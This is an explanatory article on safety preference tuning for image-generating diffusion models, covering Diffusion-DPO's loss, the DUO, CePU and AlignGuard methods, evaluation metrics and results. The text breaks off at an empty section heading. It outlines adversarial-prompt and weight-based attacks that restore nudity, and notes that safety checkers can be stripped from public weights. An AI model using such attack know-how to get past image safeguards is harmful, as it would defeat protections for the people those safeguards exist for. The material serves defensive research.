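# Safety preference data and safety preference tuning for image-generating diffusion models

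## How image generators learn from pairs of images

Safety preference tuning is a way to make text-to-image generators less likely to produce harmful pictures. Developers train a finished generator a little further on pairs of images that share a prompt. One image is harmless, and the other shows nudity, gore or other unwanted content. The training raises the probability of the harmless image and lowers that of the other. If it works, the generator draws something harmless even when the prompt asks for harmful content. The idea comes from language models, which developers tune on pairs of better and worse answers. Since 2024 several research groups have applied it to images. Their systems obtain the pairs in quite different ways, but most start from the same training formula, Diffusion-DPO (direct preference optimization for diffusion models), and report their results using the same few measures.

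### From noise to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise from random static in many small steps. Training runs in the other direction. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out and most later work inherits, each training step takes a real image $x_0$, picks a step number $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draws a field of random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

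$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. On their schedule the mixture at step 500 holds the image at a weight of about 0.28 and the noise at about 0.96; at step 1,000 practically nothing of the image survives. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the mixture and the step number and outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The training loss is the squared distance between the guess and the noise that actually went in:

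$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure static. At each step, the denoiser estimates which part of the image is noise, and the program subtracts a fraction of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise, repeating down to step 1. The final picture is built from many small noise estimates, so anything that shifts them changes the picture.

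A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. The denoiser receives these along with the noisy image, so its guess depends on what the user asked for. Most systems strengthen this effect by running the denoiser twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and pushing the result further in the direction in which the prompt moved it. Stable Diffusion, the openly published family of models used in most safety studies, does this on a compressed representation of the image to reduce the computation needed, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues explain in their survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2026).

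A denoiser has hundreds of millions of weights or more, and retraining all of them takes a lot of computation, so safety researchers usually train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the adapter keeps the original million weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, one 1,000 by 4 and the other 4 by 1,000. Training then changes only 8,000 numbers. The 4 is the adapter's rank. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses rank 4 for its safety adapters, while *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) uses rank 32. A higher rank lets the adapter change the model in more ways but takes more computation to train.

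### Where the harmful images come from, and why a filter does not hold

A denoiser trained on web images reproduces what the web contains. Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images whose English portion alone held more than 2.32 billion image-text pairs. LAION's creators marked images that looked inappropriate but left them in, and they advised against deploying models trained on the collection without careful investigation. Stable Diffusion's developers also kept the marked images.

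In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion a short, ambiguous prompt that did not ask for nudity. They used 50 versions that differed only in the country named, and made 100 images for each. Over 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. The training data was skewed in the same way. Of the 100 training images closest to the Japanese version of the phrase, 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. Filtering the data before training helps only partly. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on images that its developers had filtered for sexual content, and Schramowski and colleagues still found a weaker skew. They also argue against removing such material altogether, because later safety methods need the model to have some representation of harmful content in order to steer away from it.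 Park and colleagues consider careful curation infeasible for collections of this size.

The other obvious remedy is to filter images after they are generated. Stable Diffusion's software comes with a safety checker, a classifier that withholds finished images it classifies as inappropriate. Users cannot remove the checker when the generator runs on a company's own servers, but it is a separate piece of code, so once the weights are public anyone can run the generator without it. Schramowski and colleagues saw signs of this on Lexica, a website for AI images, which produced pictures they knew the checker would withhold, apparently without restriction. Liu and colleagues note that prompt filters can be left out in the same way, and Park and colleagues add that an image classifier also blocks harmless pictures by mistake.

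Preference tuning builds the safety measure into the denoiser's weights, leaving no separate component to delete. A LoRA adapter published as its own file can be deleted, however, so Liu and colleagues recommend merging it into the original weights before release, which makes the change hard to undo. Someone with the weights can still train them further.

### The preference loss, step by step

Diffusion-DPO rests on an older model of choice. Suppose every image $x$ has, for a prompt $c$, a hidden reward $r(x,c)$ that measures how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a judge picks the first image, $x^w$ (the winner), over the second, $x^l$ (the loser):

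$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(x^w,c)}}{e^{r(x^w,c)} + e^{r(x^l,c)}} = \sigma\big(r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a reward lead of 3 gives about 0.95.

With a reward in hand, one would want a generator that earns a lot of it without forgetting how to draw. The usual objective for a generator $p_\theta$ says so directly:

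$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x,c)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the generator for departing from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the original generator. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard way to optimize this objective is to fit a reward model to human choices and then train the generator against it with reinforcement learning, which is laborious and often unstable.

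Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut for language models. The objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

The best generator, $p^*$, is the old one with each image's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum because the objective can be written as $\beta\log Z(c) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)$. The first term does not depend on the generator, and the second is largest, at zero, when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

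Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, since it runs over every possible image. But the solution also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, in which $Z(c)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the generator they are training in the place of $p^*$ and ask it to make the observed choices as probable as possible:

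$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w|c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l|c)}\right)$$

This method scores an image by the ratio of the probabilities that the tuned generator and its frozen copy assign to it. This score replaces a separate reward model, so the only training data needed is a fixed set of image pairs.

The probability of a language model's answer is easy to compute word by word, but the probability of a diffusion model's image is hard to compute because it sums over every denoising path that could end in that image. Wallace and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO. In Park and colleagues' account, the method assigns the reward to the whole path from noise to image, and the derivation used for answers also works for paths. A standard inequality then gives an upper bound on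 the loss that splits into one term per denoising step. Training can therefore pick a single step at random for each pair, as ordinary diffusion training does.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write out the last move. At any one step, the tuned model and the reference model each describe the slightly cleaner image as a bell curve. The two curves have the same width and differ only in their centres, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. If $\mu_q$ is the correct centre, which one can calculate because the clean image is known, the average logarithm of the ratio is

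$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(\|\mu_q - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|\mu_q - \mu_\theta\|^2\right)$$

This is positive when the tuned model lands closer to the truth than the reference does. Each centre is in turn a simple function of the predicted noise, so distances between centres are proportional to errors in predicting noise. Write $e = \|\epsilon - \epsilon(x_t,t,c)\|^2$ for such an error, with a subscript for the model and a superscript for the image. The loss becomes

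$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

In this form $\beta$ includes the number of steps and the factors that vary from step to step, which is partly why a value like 1,000 is not unusual. The computation is short. The pseudo-code in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) draws one step and one noise field, applies both to the two images, runs the two models on each, and combines the four errors. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *ColorFLUX* (2026), a system for colouring old photographs, put an extra factor of one half in front of the errors, so $\beta$ must be twice as large to have the same effect. Some newer generators predict a velocity, the direction of travel between noise and image, instead of the noise. The same formula applies, with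 velocity errors replacing noise errors.

### One pair, worked through

Take $\beta = 1{,}000$ and errors averaged over all the values in the image. On the preferred image the tuned model has an error of 0.100 where the reference had 0.102. On the rejected image it has 0.121 where the reference had 0.120. The tuned model has thus improved by 0.002 on the first and worsened by 0.001 on the second:

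$$-1{,}000\times\big[(0.100-0.102)-(0.121-0.120)\big] = -1{,}000\times(-0.003) = 3$$

The sigmoid of 3 is 0.953, so the loss is about 0.049. Before tuning, the two models are identical, so the argument is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Differences in the third decimal place were enough to bring the loss most of the way to zero.

Only two of the four errors can change during training. Lowering $e^w_\theta$ makes the model better at denoising the preferred image, so its denoising paths lead to it more often. Raising $e^l_\theta$ makes the model worse at denoising the rejected image and turns the paths away from it. The two reference errors are constants that serve as a baseline. Some images are easier to denoise than others regardless of preference, and subtracting the reference error leaves only the change due to tuning. The sigmoid sets how strongly each pair affects the model. In the example,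 the effect is about a tenth of what it was at the start, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or only barely correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make a language model degenerate.

Not every paper prints the signs in this formula correctly. Park and colleagues put a plus in front of the rejected image's reference error, which would make the argument 243 in the example above and the loss zero before the model had learned anything. Their own explanation of the formula has a minus there, as do the versions that Wang, Fu, Liu and their respective colleagues print.

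The correct formula has a more serious problem, which is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in error. Suppose the tuned model gets worse on the preferred image, from 0.102 to 0.104, and much worse on the rejected one, from 0.120 to 0.125. The gap is again 0.003 and the loss again 0.049, although the model now draws both images less well. Fu and colleagues saw this happen when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the standard loss. The gap widened as intended, but both errors rose and image quality fell. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in a small diffusion model that they trained to produce points on a circle inside a 32-dimensional space. When they tuned it to prefer the right half, the points moved to the right, but many also left the circle. For images, leaving the circle corresponds to producing something that no longer looks like a picture.

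### When the preferred image ignores the prompt

In ordinary preference data, both images are attempts to follow the prompt, and people usually choose the one that follows it more closely or looks better. In a safety pair, the prompt describes something harmful, the rejected image shows it, and the preferred image, the safe counterpart, leaves it out. The rejected image therefore matches the prompt better than the preferred one.

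Training does not distinguish between the intended lesson (leave out the harm) and a broader one (follow the prompt less closely), because both lower the loss. To counter this, Liu and colleagues also show the model the same two images under a harmless prompt, which the safe image matches better. How well this works is largely an empirical question, so every study of safety tuning also has to measure how well the model still follows harmless prompts.

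The safe counterpart matters as much as the unsafe image. Park and colleagues give the example of training on only an unsafe image, a picture of a naked woman in a forest. Pushing the model away from it would damage the model's ability to draw women and forests as well as nudity, because nothing in the image marks which part is the problem. If the preferred image shows the same woman in the same forest, clothed, the pull towards one image and the push away from the other roughly cancel on everything they share, and the remaining training signal concentrates on the difference. The more closely the two images match, the better the pair isolates the unsafe content. Liu and colleagues assume that the safe image is always the preferred one for an unsafe prompt, so no human needs to compare the two.

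The reference model's role is also odder here than in ordinary tuning, because the penalty holds the tuned model close to the generator whose behaviour needs correcting. Under the closed-form solution, if the reference draws an unsafe image for some prompt 40% of the time, and safe images carry a reward higher by $3\beta$, the ideal tuned model still draws an unsafe one about 3% of the time. With a finite reward this probability never reaches zero, so even perfectly executed Diffusion-DPO makes harmful images rarer without removing the model's ability to draw them.

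### How the studies keep score

The central measure is the unsafe rate, the share of generated images that an automatic classifier flags as harmful. Several papers call it inappropriate probability (IP). It comes from Schramowski and colleagues, who counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. Q16 detects a broad range of inappropriate content, and LAION's creators had already used it to annotate their dataset. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. Schramowski and colleagues counted only its detections of exposed genitalia, not of other provocative content, so a study that uses a different criterion for nudity will get a different rate from the same images.

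The test prompts most often come from I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which the same group built from prompts that real users had typed. They described seven kinds of content (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) with 26 keywords and phrases, searched Lexica for each, and took the prompts behind the top 250 images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Because the search matched images and not wording, many of the prompts look innocent, and a blocklist of bad words would have missed most of those that led to inappropriate images. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic, yet 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them counted as inappropriate, from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

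Low unsafe rates are hard to interpret because classifiers can flag harmless images, as Q16 tends to do. Schramowski and colleagues estimated their combined test's false-positive rate at roughly the 9% overall unsafe rate that their strongest safety setting reached. Liu and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 6% on 3,000 captions of ordinary photographs. When a tuned model's unsafe rate is below 10%, classifier errors may account for much of it, so a difference between 9% and 7% is weak evidence about which of two models is safer.

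Two further scores measure how much the tuning worsens the model's ordinary output, normally using harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. FID (Fréchet inception distance) passes generated and real images through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the two sets of outputs are, with lower values better. It depends heavily on the size and choice of the comparison set. Ho and colleagues got 3.17 for their model against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones. Schramowski and colleagues report 14.43 for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 30,000 images, while Liu and colleagues report 69.77 for the closely related version 1.5 on 3,000 captions. FID figures are therefore comparable only within the same study and under the same set-up.

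CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches its prompt, using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Higher is better, and untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 33.52 in Liu and colleagues' test. Some papers, including Schramowski and colleagues', report a distance instead of a similarity, so lower is better. On unsafe prompts, a higher similarity is no longer better, because a successfully safety-tuned model should produce images that match them poorly.

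## DUO: pairs made by editing the unsafe image

Park and colleagues presented Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) at NeurIPS 2024 and describe it as the first use of preference optimization to remove content from an image generator. DUO addresses a weakness in concept erasure, the family of methods that edit a model so that it can no longer draw a named concept. Many of these methods work through the prompt. ESD, an early example, trains the denoiser to predict the same noise whether or not the prompt contains the unwanted word. The model then behaves as if the word were missing, but it can still draw the concept. Nudity has many synonyms and indirect descriptions, and automated attacks find wordings that people would not think of, so Park and colleagues consider it infeasible to block every prompt that could produce it. DUO trains on images instead, so that the change should hold whatever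 the prompt.

Tuning an image model requires a matched safe image to identify which features the model should forget, as the example of the woman in the forest showed. The loss treats every difference between the two images as something to forget, harmful or not, so much of DUO's design aims to keep the differences small.

### Making the safe counterpart

The simplest way to get a safe counterpart is to swap the unsafe word in the prompt for a harmless one and generate again, but Park and colleagues found that this often changed unrelated parts of the picture as well. This is partly because early denoising steps set the overall layout and later ones fill in detail (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*). The prompt steers the denoiser from the first step, so a changed word can alter the pose, framing and background. A preference loss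 would then train the model away from those features along with the nudity.

DUO uses SDEdit, an existing image-editing technique, to avoid this. The model first generates the unsafe image. DUO adds noise to that image, up to 75% of the way through the noise schedule, and has the model denoise it again under different instructions. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the noisy mixture at that point weights the original image by about 0.24 and the noise by about 0.97. Enough of the original remains to fix the coarse arrangement of the scene, while the model redraws the finer content.

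Guidance, the extra push that most generators give the prompt, determines what the model redraws. To steer away from a concept, the usual implementation puts the unsafe prompt $c^-$ where the empty prompt would be:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c^-) + 7.5\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c^+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c^-)\big)$$

Here $c^+$ is the safe prompt, which describes clothing in the case of nudity, and 7.5 is the guidance strength that Park and colleagues used. Each step moves towards $c^+$ and away from $c^-$. The resulting picture has much the same composition, without the unsafe element.

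For nudity, Park and colleagues made 256 pairs this way. They ran NudeNet on both images and generated a new one whenever the unsafe image showed no nudity or the safe one did. The model itself generates all the images, so the method needs no real explicit photographs. It also needs little data. When they varied the number of pairs from 1 to 1,024, the defence against adversarial prompts improved up to about 64 pairs and hardly changed after that.

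SafeGen, which another group developed at about the same time, also trains on image pairs, but its safe image is a blurred copy of the unsafe one. Park and colleagues argue that training a model to produce blurred images may damage its ability to generate images, and that a blurred copy gives less selective guidance about what to remove.

### Keeping the rest of the model intact

DUO's loss starts from Diffusion-DPO, with the edited image as the winner and the original as the loser. In preliminary experiments the built-in penalty for departing from the reference model did not protect the model's other abilities well enough, so Park and colleagues added an output-preserving term:

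$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DUO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\|^2$$

The symbol $x_T$ stands for pure static, the input at the very first step of generation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The tuned model has to give the same answer as the frozen one when it sees nothing but noise. (The formula in their paper has this term inside a bracket with a minus sign in front, which would reward the model for drifting. Their explanation and results make sense only if it is added.)

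The term applies only at full noise because at any lower noise level the input still contains part of the image. Matching the reference model on a partly noised unsafe image would require the tuned model to keep denoising that image well, which the preference loss trains it not to do. Pure noise contains no trace of the unsafe image, so the two parts of the loss do not conflict.

It also makes sense to preserve the model's output at full noise, because the layout begins to form there. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they trained only on the early 70% of denoising steps, FID rose to 69.7, compared with 15.4 for training on all steps and 15.2 for training on the last 70%. They did not run that experiment on DUO, but Park and colleagues' ablation of DUO suggests the same. When they removed the output-preserving term and kept the penalty weak, pictures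 of ordinary scenes became unrecognizable. With the term, the model still produced plausible images at the same setting, and the defence against attacks was about as strong.

Park and colleagues also froze the cross-attention layers, the parts of the denoiser through which the encoded prompt reaches the image. Training these layers could lower the loss by changing how the model responds to particular words, and an attacker could get around that with other words. With these layers frozen, the LoRA adapter has to change the parts that process the image.

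A single adapter did not remove violence well, which Park and colleagues attribute to its many subcategories, and training was less stable than for nudity. So they split violence into blood, suffering, guns and horror, made 64 pairs for each, trained a separate adapter on each set and merged the four. The safe prompts asked for comfort, enjoyment or peace. These prompts mostly change the mood, whereas adding clothes to a figure is a specific visual edit, so the violence pairs probably isolate the harmful content less well.

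### The penalty weight

The main setting in DUO is the penalty weight $\beta$. Park and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 at values of 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Because $\beta$ multiplies the error gap inside the sigmoid, a larger value makes the first training updates larger. To compensate, they lowered the learning rate in proportion, from 0.0003 at $\beta=100$ to 0.000015 at $\beta=2{,}000$, so that every run starts at roughly the same speed.

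After that, $\beta$ sets how quickly a pair's influence on the weights fades as the error gap between its safe and unsafe images grows. In the previous section's worked example, the tuned model had opened a gap of 0.003. At $\beta=2{,}000$, a pair with that gap has about 0.5% of its starting influence, and at $\beta=1{,}000$ about 10%. At $\beta=100$ it still has about 85%, so training keeps widening the gap and the model ends up further from its starting point. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the influence hardly fades at all, and the loss simply rewards denoising the safe image better and the unsafe one worse, without limit. Near that extreme, Park and colleagues saw somewhat degraded images and changes in pictures of unrelated things.

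### Results under attack

Park and colleagues tested the tuned model against two kinds of attack. The first used adversarial prompts that other researchers had already optimized, 295 for nudity (from two methods) and 250 for violence, and needed no access to the generator's weights. These prompts were not optimized against DUO, so new ones that were might work better. The second attack used the weights, following the model's gradients to find an input that brings the unsafe content back. It is the harder test because they ran it separately against each tuned model.

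They scored each attack by the defence success rate, the share of its images in which a judge finds no unsafe content. For nudity, the judge was NudeNet, which counted exposed female breasts as well as genitals, a broader criterion than Schramowski and colleagues used. To measure side effects, they generated images from the original and tuned models with the same prompt and starting noise, then compared them using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

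DUO prevented nudity in nearly 90% of cases under every attack. Its ordinary images stayed about as close to the original model's as those of SPM, the concept-erasure method that had preserved them best. Lowering $\beta$ improved the defence up to a point, after which the gains shrank and the model rapidly lost its other abilities. Park and colleagues recommend $\beta=500$ against prompt attacks and $\beta=250$ against attacks that use the model's weights. Training with different random seeds gave similar results.

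Under prompt attacks, the tuned model drew recognizable safe pictures, but under the attack on the weights it produced completely corrupted images. These count as successful defences in the rates because NudeNet finds no nudity in them. That may be acceptable for safety, since the attacker gets nothing usable, but the model has not learned to draw the safe counterpart in those cases. Park and colleagues found it hard to block this kind of attack unless the output stopped resembling a normal picture. They take this as a sign that a defence against someone who holds the weights has to remove the internal features completely, because a defence that only bypasses them will fail.

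DUO let through more unsafe images for violence than for nudity, though it still resisted attacks better than the older methods at a similar level of preservation. The trade-off was also steeper, with FID on ordinary captions rising from 13.4 at $\beta=1{,}000$ to 18.3 at $\beta=500$, while for nudity it barely changed between 500 and 250. Park and colleagues think violence is harder to unlearn because it is more abstract and complex. Their choice of judge may also have contributed. They asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, whether each image might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety. A gloomy but harmless picture could be flagged under that question, so the violence and nudity rates are not directly comparable.

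Removing one concept could also damage others that look like it. Park and colleagues had the violence-tuned model draw ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam, which share their colour with blood, and report that it still could. They nevertheless list as a limitation that DUO may affect harmless concepts that look too much like the removed one, and suggest adding pairs that cover such cases. They also applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different, transformer-based denoiser, and found that it removed nudity there too.

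### Models that draw in a few steps

DUO's loss assumes a generator that makes an image in many small steps, typically 50 to 100. Many deployed generators are now distilled, meaning developers have trained a copy of a slower model to produce an image in two to eight steps. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the noise-prediction error Diffusion-DPO relies on is a poor training signal for these distilled models.

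In an ordinary diffusion model, predicting the noise and predicting the finished image amount to the same task. If $\hat{x}_0$ is the clean image implied by the model's noise estimate, then

$$\|x_0 - \hat{x}_0\|^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

so lowering one error lowers the other in proportion. Some distilled models, including the latent consistency models (LCMs) that Patel and colleagues mainly study, calculate their output differently. They blend $\hat{x}_0$ with the noisy input in proportions that change from step to step, and the simple proportionality no longer holds. Patel and colleagues also tried the error in the finished image directly and found that this did not work well either. They attribute this to the way a distilled model works: it needs its guesses at the final image to agree from one noise level to the next, and the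 image error does nothing to maintain that agreement.

Their method, consistency-enforced preference-driven unlearning (CePU), therefore makes the agreement itself the training signal. It adds the same noise field to one image at two nearby levels, 20 steps apart out of 1,000, and asks the model for the final image from each. With $f$ for the model's guess at the final image, the score for an image is

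$$\Delta = \|f_\theta(x_t) - f_\theta(x_{t-20})\|^2 - \|f_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-20})\|^2$$

and the loss keeps the shape of Diffusion-DPO, $-\log\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)\big)$. Training makes the guesses agree more closely on the safe image and less closely on the unsafe one. The derivation is not airtight. The exact formula for the reward also contains terms that link distant steps, and CePU drops them because they are expensive to compute. Patel and colleagues give a small example in which the exact reward is $+\tfrac12$ and their version is $-\tfrac12$, and they call the signal a heuristic that has to prove itself in experiments.

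CePU also has its own term for preserving ordinary ability. It keeps the tuned model's prediction close to the frozen model's on noisy versions of the safe image, under the safe prompt. Unlike DUO's term, it can work at many noise levels without interfering with unlearning, because it doesn't use the unsafe image.

Patel and colleagues made the pairs with SDEdit, as DUO does, using 800 prompts that ask for nudity and the same prompts with the nudity-related words removed. They used the same pairs for every preference method they compared, so differences in the data cannot explain differences in the results. They then generated images from six sets of prompts meant to draw out nudity, several of them adversarial, and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet found. The table gives these counts for three distilled models, with LPIPS on 1,000 ordinary prompts in brackets; lower is better for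 both.

| Distilled model | Untuned | DUO, $\beta=100$ | CePU, $\beta=500$ | CePU, $\beta=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper-V8-LCM | 3,120 | 301 (0.0542) | 130 (0.0834) | 225 (0.0346) |
| DreamShaper-V7-LCM | 2,554 | 302 (0.0405) | 202 (0.0332) | 659 (0.0123) |
| SD-Turbo | 876 | 98 (0.0835) | 6 (0.0794) | 66 (0.0400) |

DUO works on distilled models, removing about 90% of the detections at its weakest penalty, but CePU removes more with a similar effect on ordinary images. On DreamShaper-V8-LCM, the CePU setting that Patel and colleagues chose for their main comparison (500) changes ordinary images more than DUO does, but a setting of 1,000 beats DUO on both measures. On each of the other models, at least one of these two settings beats DUO on both measures. The advantage on SD-Turbo is notable because its developers distilled it by a different technique, which does not rely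 on consistency between steps.

The larger difference is how quickly DUO weakens as $\beta$ rises. On DreamShaper-V8-LCM, 2,270 detections remained at $\beta=250$ and 2,920 at $\beta=500$, the value Park and colleagues recommended for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Part of this may come from the training settings, since Patel and colleagues used a learning rate one third as high as Park and colleagues did at the same $\beta$. The two methods also measure different kinds of error, so equal values of $\beta$ do not mean equal penalties. A fairer comparison is how much each method improves safety for a given change in ordinary images, and CePU still does better on that measure.

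Another option is to apply DUO to the slow model and then distil it, which Patel and colleagues tried with Stable Diffusion 1.5. DUO cut the detections on I2P prompts from 291 to 21, and 20 remained after distillation. Running CePU directly on an already distilled version left 19. DUO's effect survived distillation in this test, so CePU's advantage there is mainly that it needs less compute. Distilling took about 24 hours on four graphics processors, while CePU took about 15 minutes on one.

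Patel and colleagues also used the methods to make a model forget a particular film actor's face. On DreamShaper-V8-LCM, DUO and CePU both removed the two actors tested, but DUO did more damage to other people's faces. A face classifier recognized four other celebrities in 68% of the untuned model's pictures of them, in 26% to 28% after DUO, and in 55% to 59% after CePU. Park and colleagues had warned of this side effect on similar-looking concepts.

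A clothed person is a natural counterpart to a naked one, but a church or a golf ball has no obvious counterpart. So for objects, Patel and colleagues dropped the preferred image from the loss and relied on the preservation term to protect everything else. They did not test violence, hate or self-harm, and all of their scores came from automatic judges.

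## AlignGuard: prompts written by a language model and one adapter per kind of harm

Park and colleagues tuned DUO to remove one kind of content at a time, and they had to split violence into four parts to get a usable result. Developers who publish an image generator need to prevent many more kinds of harmful images. Liu and colleagues designed AlignGuard to cover 723 harmful concepts with one small adapter. They estimate that this is about seven times as many as earlier methods could handle, because those methods degraded the generator when removing more than about 100.

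Liu and colleagues posted the AlignGuard paper as SafetyDPO in December 2024 and retitled it in June 2025, but the October 2025 programme of ICCV, a computer-vision conference, still listed their poster under the old name. Two text-only methods for language models have similar names. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024), Safe-DPO means ordinary DPO trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. SafeDPO, which Kim, Kim and colleagues developed in *SafeDPO* (2026), uses pairs of answers that people have ranked by helpfulness. It swaps the ranking when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and it discards pairs in which both are unsafe.

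### Where the unsafe prompts come from

Tuning on hundreds of concepts takes thousands of prompts that make the generator draw something harmful. Human-written collections include I2P, with 4,703 prompts, and Unsafe Diffusion, with 932 in five categories. Both are small for this purpose, and I2P has no safe prompts to contrast with the unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues used both only for testing.

A language model can write prompts in much larger numbers. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, had already produced such a set, called CoPro (concepts and prompts), to train a filter that checks prompts before the generator runs. They started from a list of 723 harmful concepts and kept 145 out of training to test the filter on unseen concepts. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote short scene descriptions around each concept. It then rewrote each description to remove the harmful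 element and keep the rest, for example by placing the same person in a friendly scene. That gave 56,526 unsafe prompts, each with a safe counterpart. CoPro also includes versions in which a synonym or an adversarial string replaces the harmful word, for a total of 226,104 prompts.

Training with the safe twins greatly improved the filter. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues measured how often it rated an unsafe prompt as more dangerous than a safe one, where guessing would give 0.5. On prompts that used synonyms, the filter scored 0.914 with the twins and 0.607 without them. Matched safe examples seem to help a text filter learn which words matter, much as DUO's edited images help a generator learn which features matter.

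A prompt filter reads only text, so it can be trained on prompts that don't produce harmful images. Preference tuning trains on the images themselves, and CoPro's prompts often fail to produce harmful ones. Liu and colleagues found that Q16 or NudeNet flagged only 23% of images made from CoPro prompts, compared with 36% for I2P and 47% for Unsafe Diffusion. They blame the language model that wrote the prompts. For AlignGuard, they kept CoPro's 723 concepts but had a newer model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, write new prompts, with instructions to describe plainly harmful scenes and guidance on words that also have an innocent meaning. With the resulting dataset, CoProV2, the rate rose to 43%.

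### How CoProV2 pairs its images

Each entry in CoProV2 starts from a concept in one of the seven categories that I2P uses. The language model writes an unsafe caption of at most 15 words that contains the concept, then rewrites it as a safe caption. The generator being tuned produces an image from each caption, so each model needs its own set of images. Liu and colleagues published separate sets in January 2025 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for SDXL, a larger model in the same family. The image from the safe caption always counts as the preferred one.

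CoProV2 has 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing. That is about 22 training pairs per concept, or about 2,240 per category if the categories are equal in size.

These pairs match less closely than DUO's, which come from editing the unsafe image. Liu and colleagues generate the two images separately and rely on similar captions to make them match, but the captions may not be very similar. They describe the rewriting as a minimal change, but in the instruction printed in their supplement, they ask the language model for a very positive statement and allow one that means the opposite of the original. A grim scene may therefore be paired with a cheerful one that shares little more than its subject. The loss will then favour cheerfulness as well as the absence of harm.

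AlignGuard also describes no step for checking the images, whereas DUO's developers checked every pair with NudeNet. The unsafe rate is 0.43, so the two classifiers did not flag more than half of the rejected images. The classifiers will have missed some harmful images, but a fair share of the pairs probably still teach the model to prefer one harmless picture to another, which does not make it safer.

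Liu and colleagues justify CoProV2 by the lack of safety preference data for image generators, though a little already existed. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024) had introduced a safety-oriented preference set called Pick-Safety six months earlier, and DUO had its own pairs. But CoProV2 covers many more kinds of harm than DUO's pairs.

### Two loss terms on the same pair

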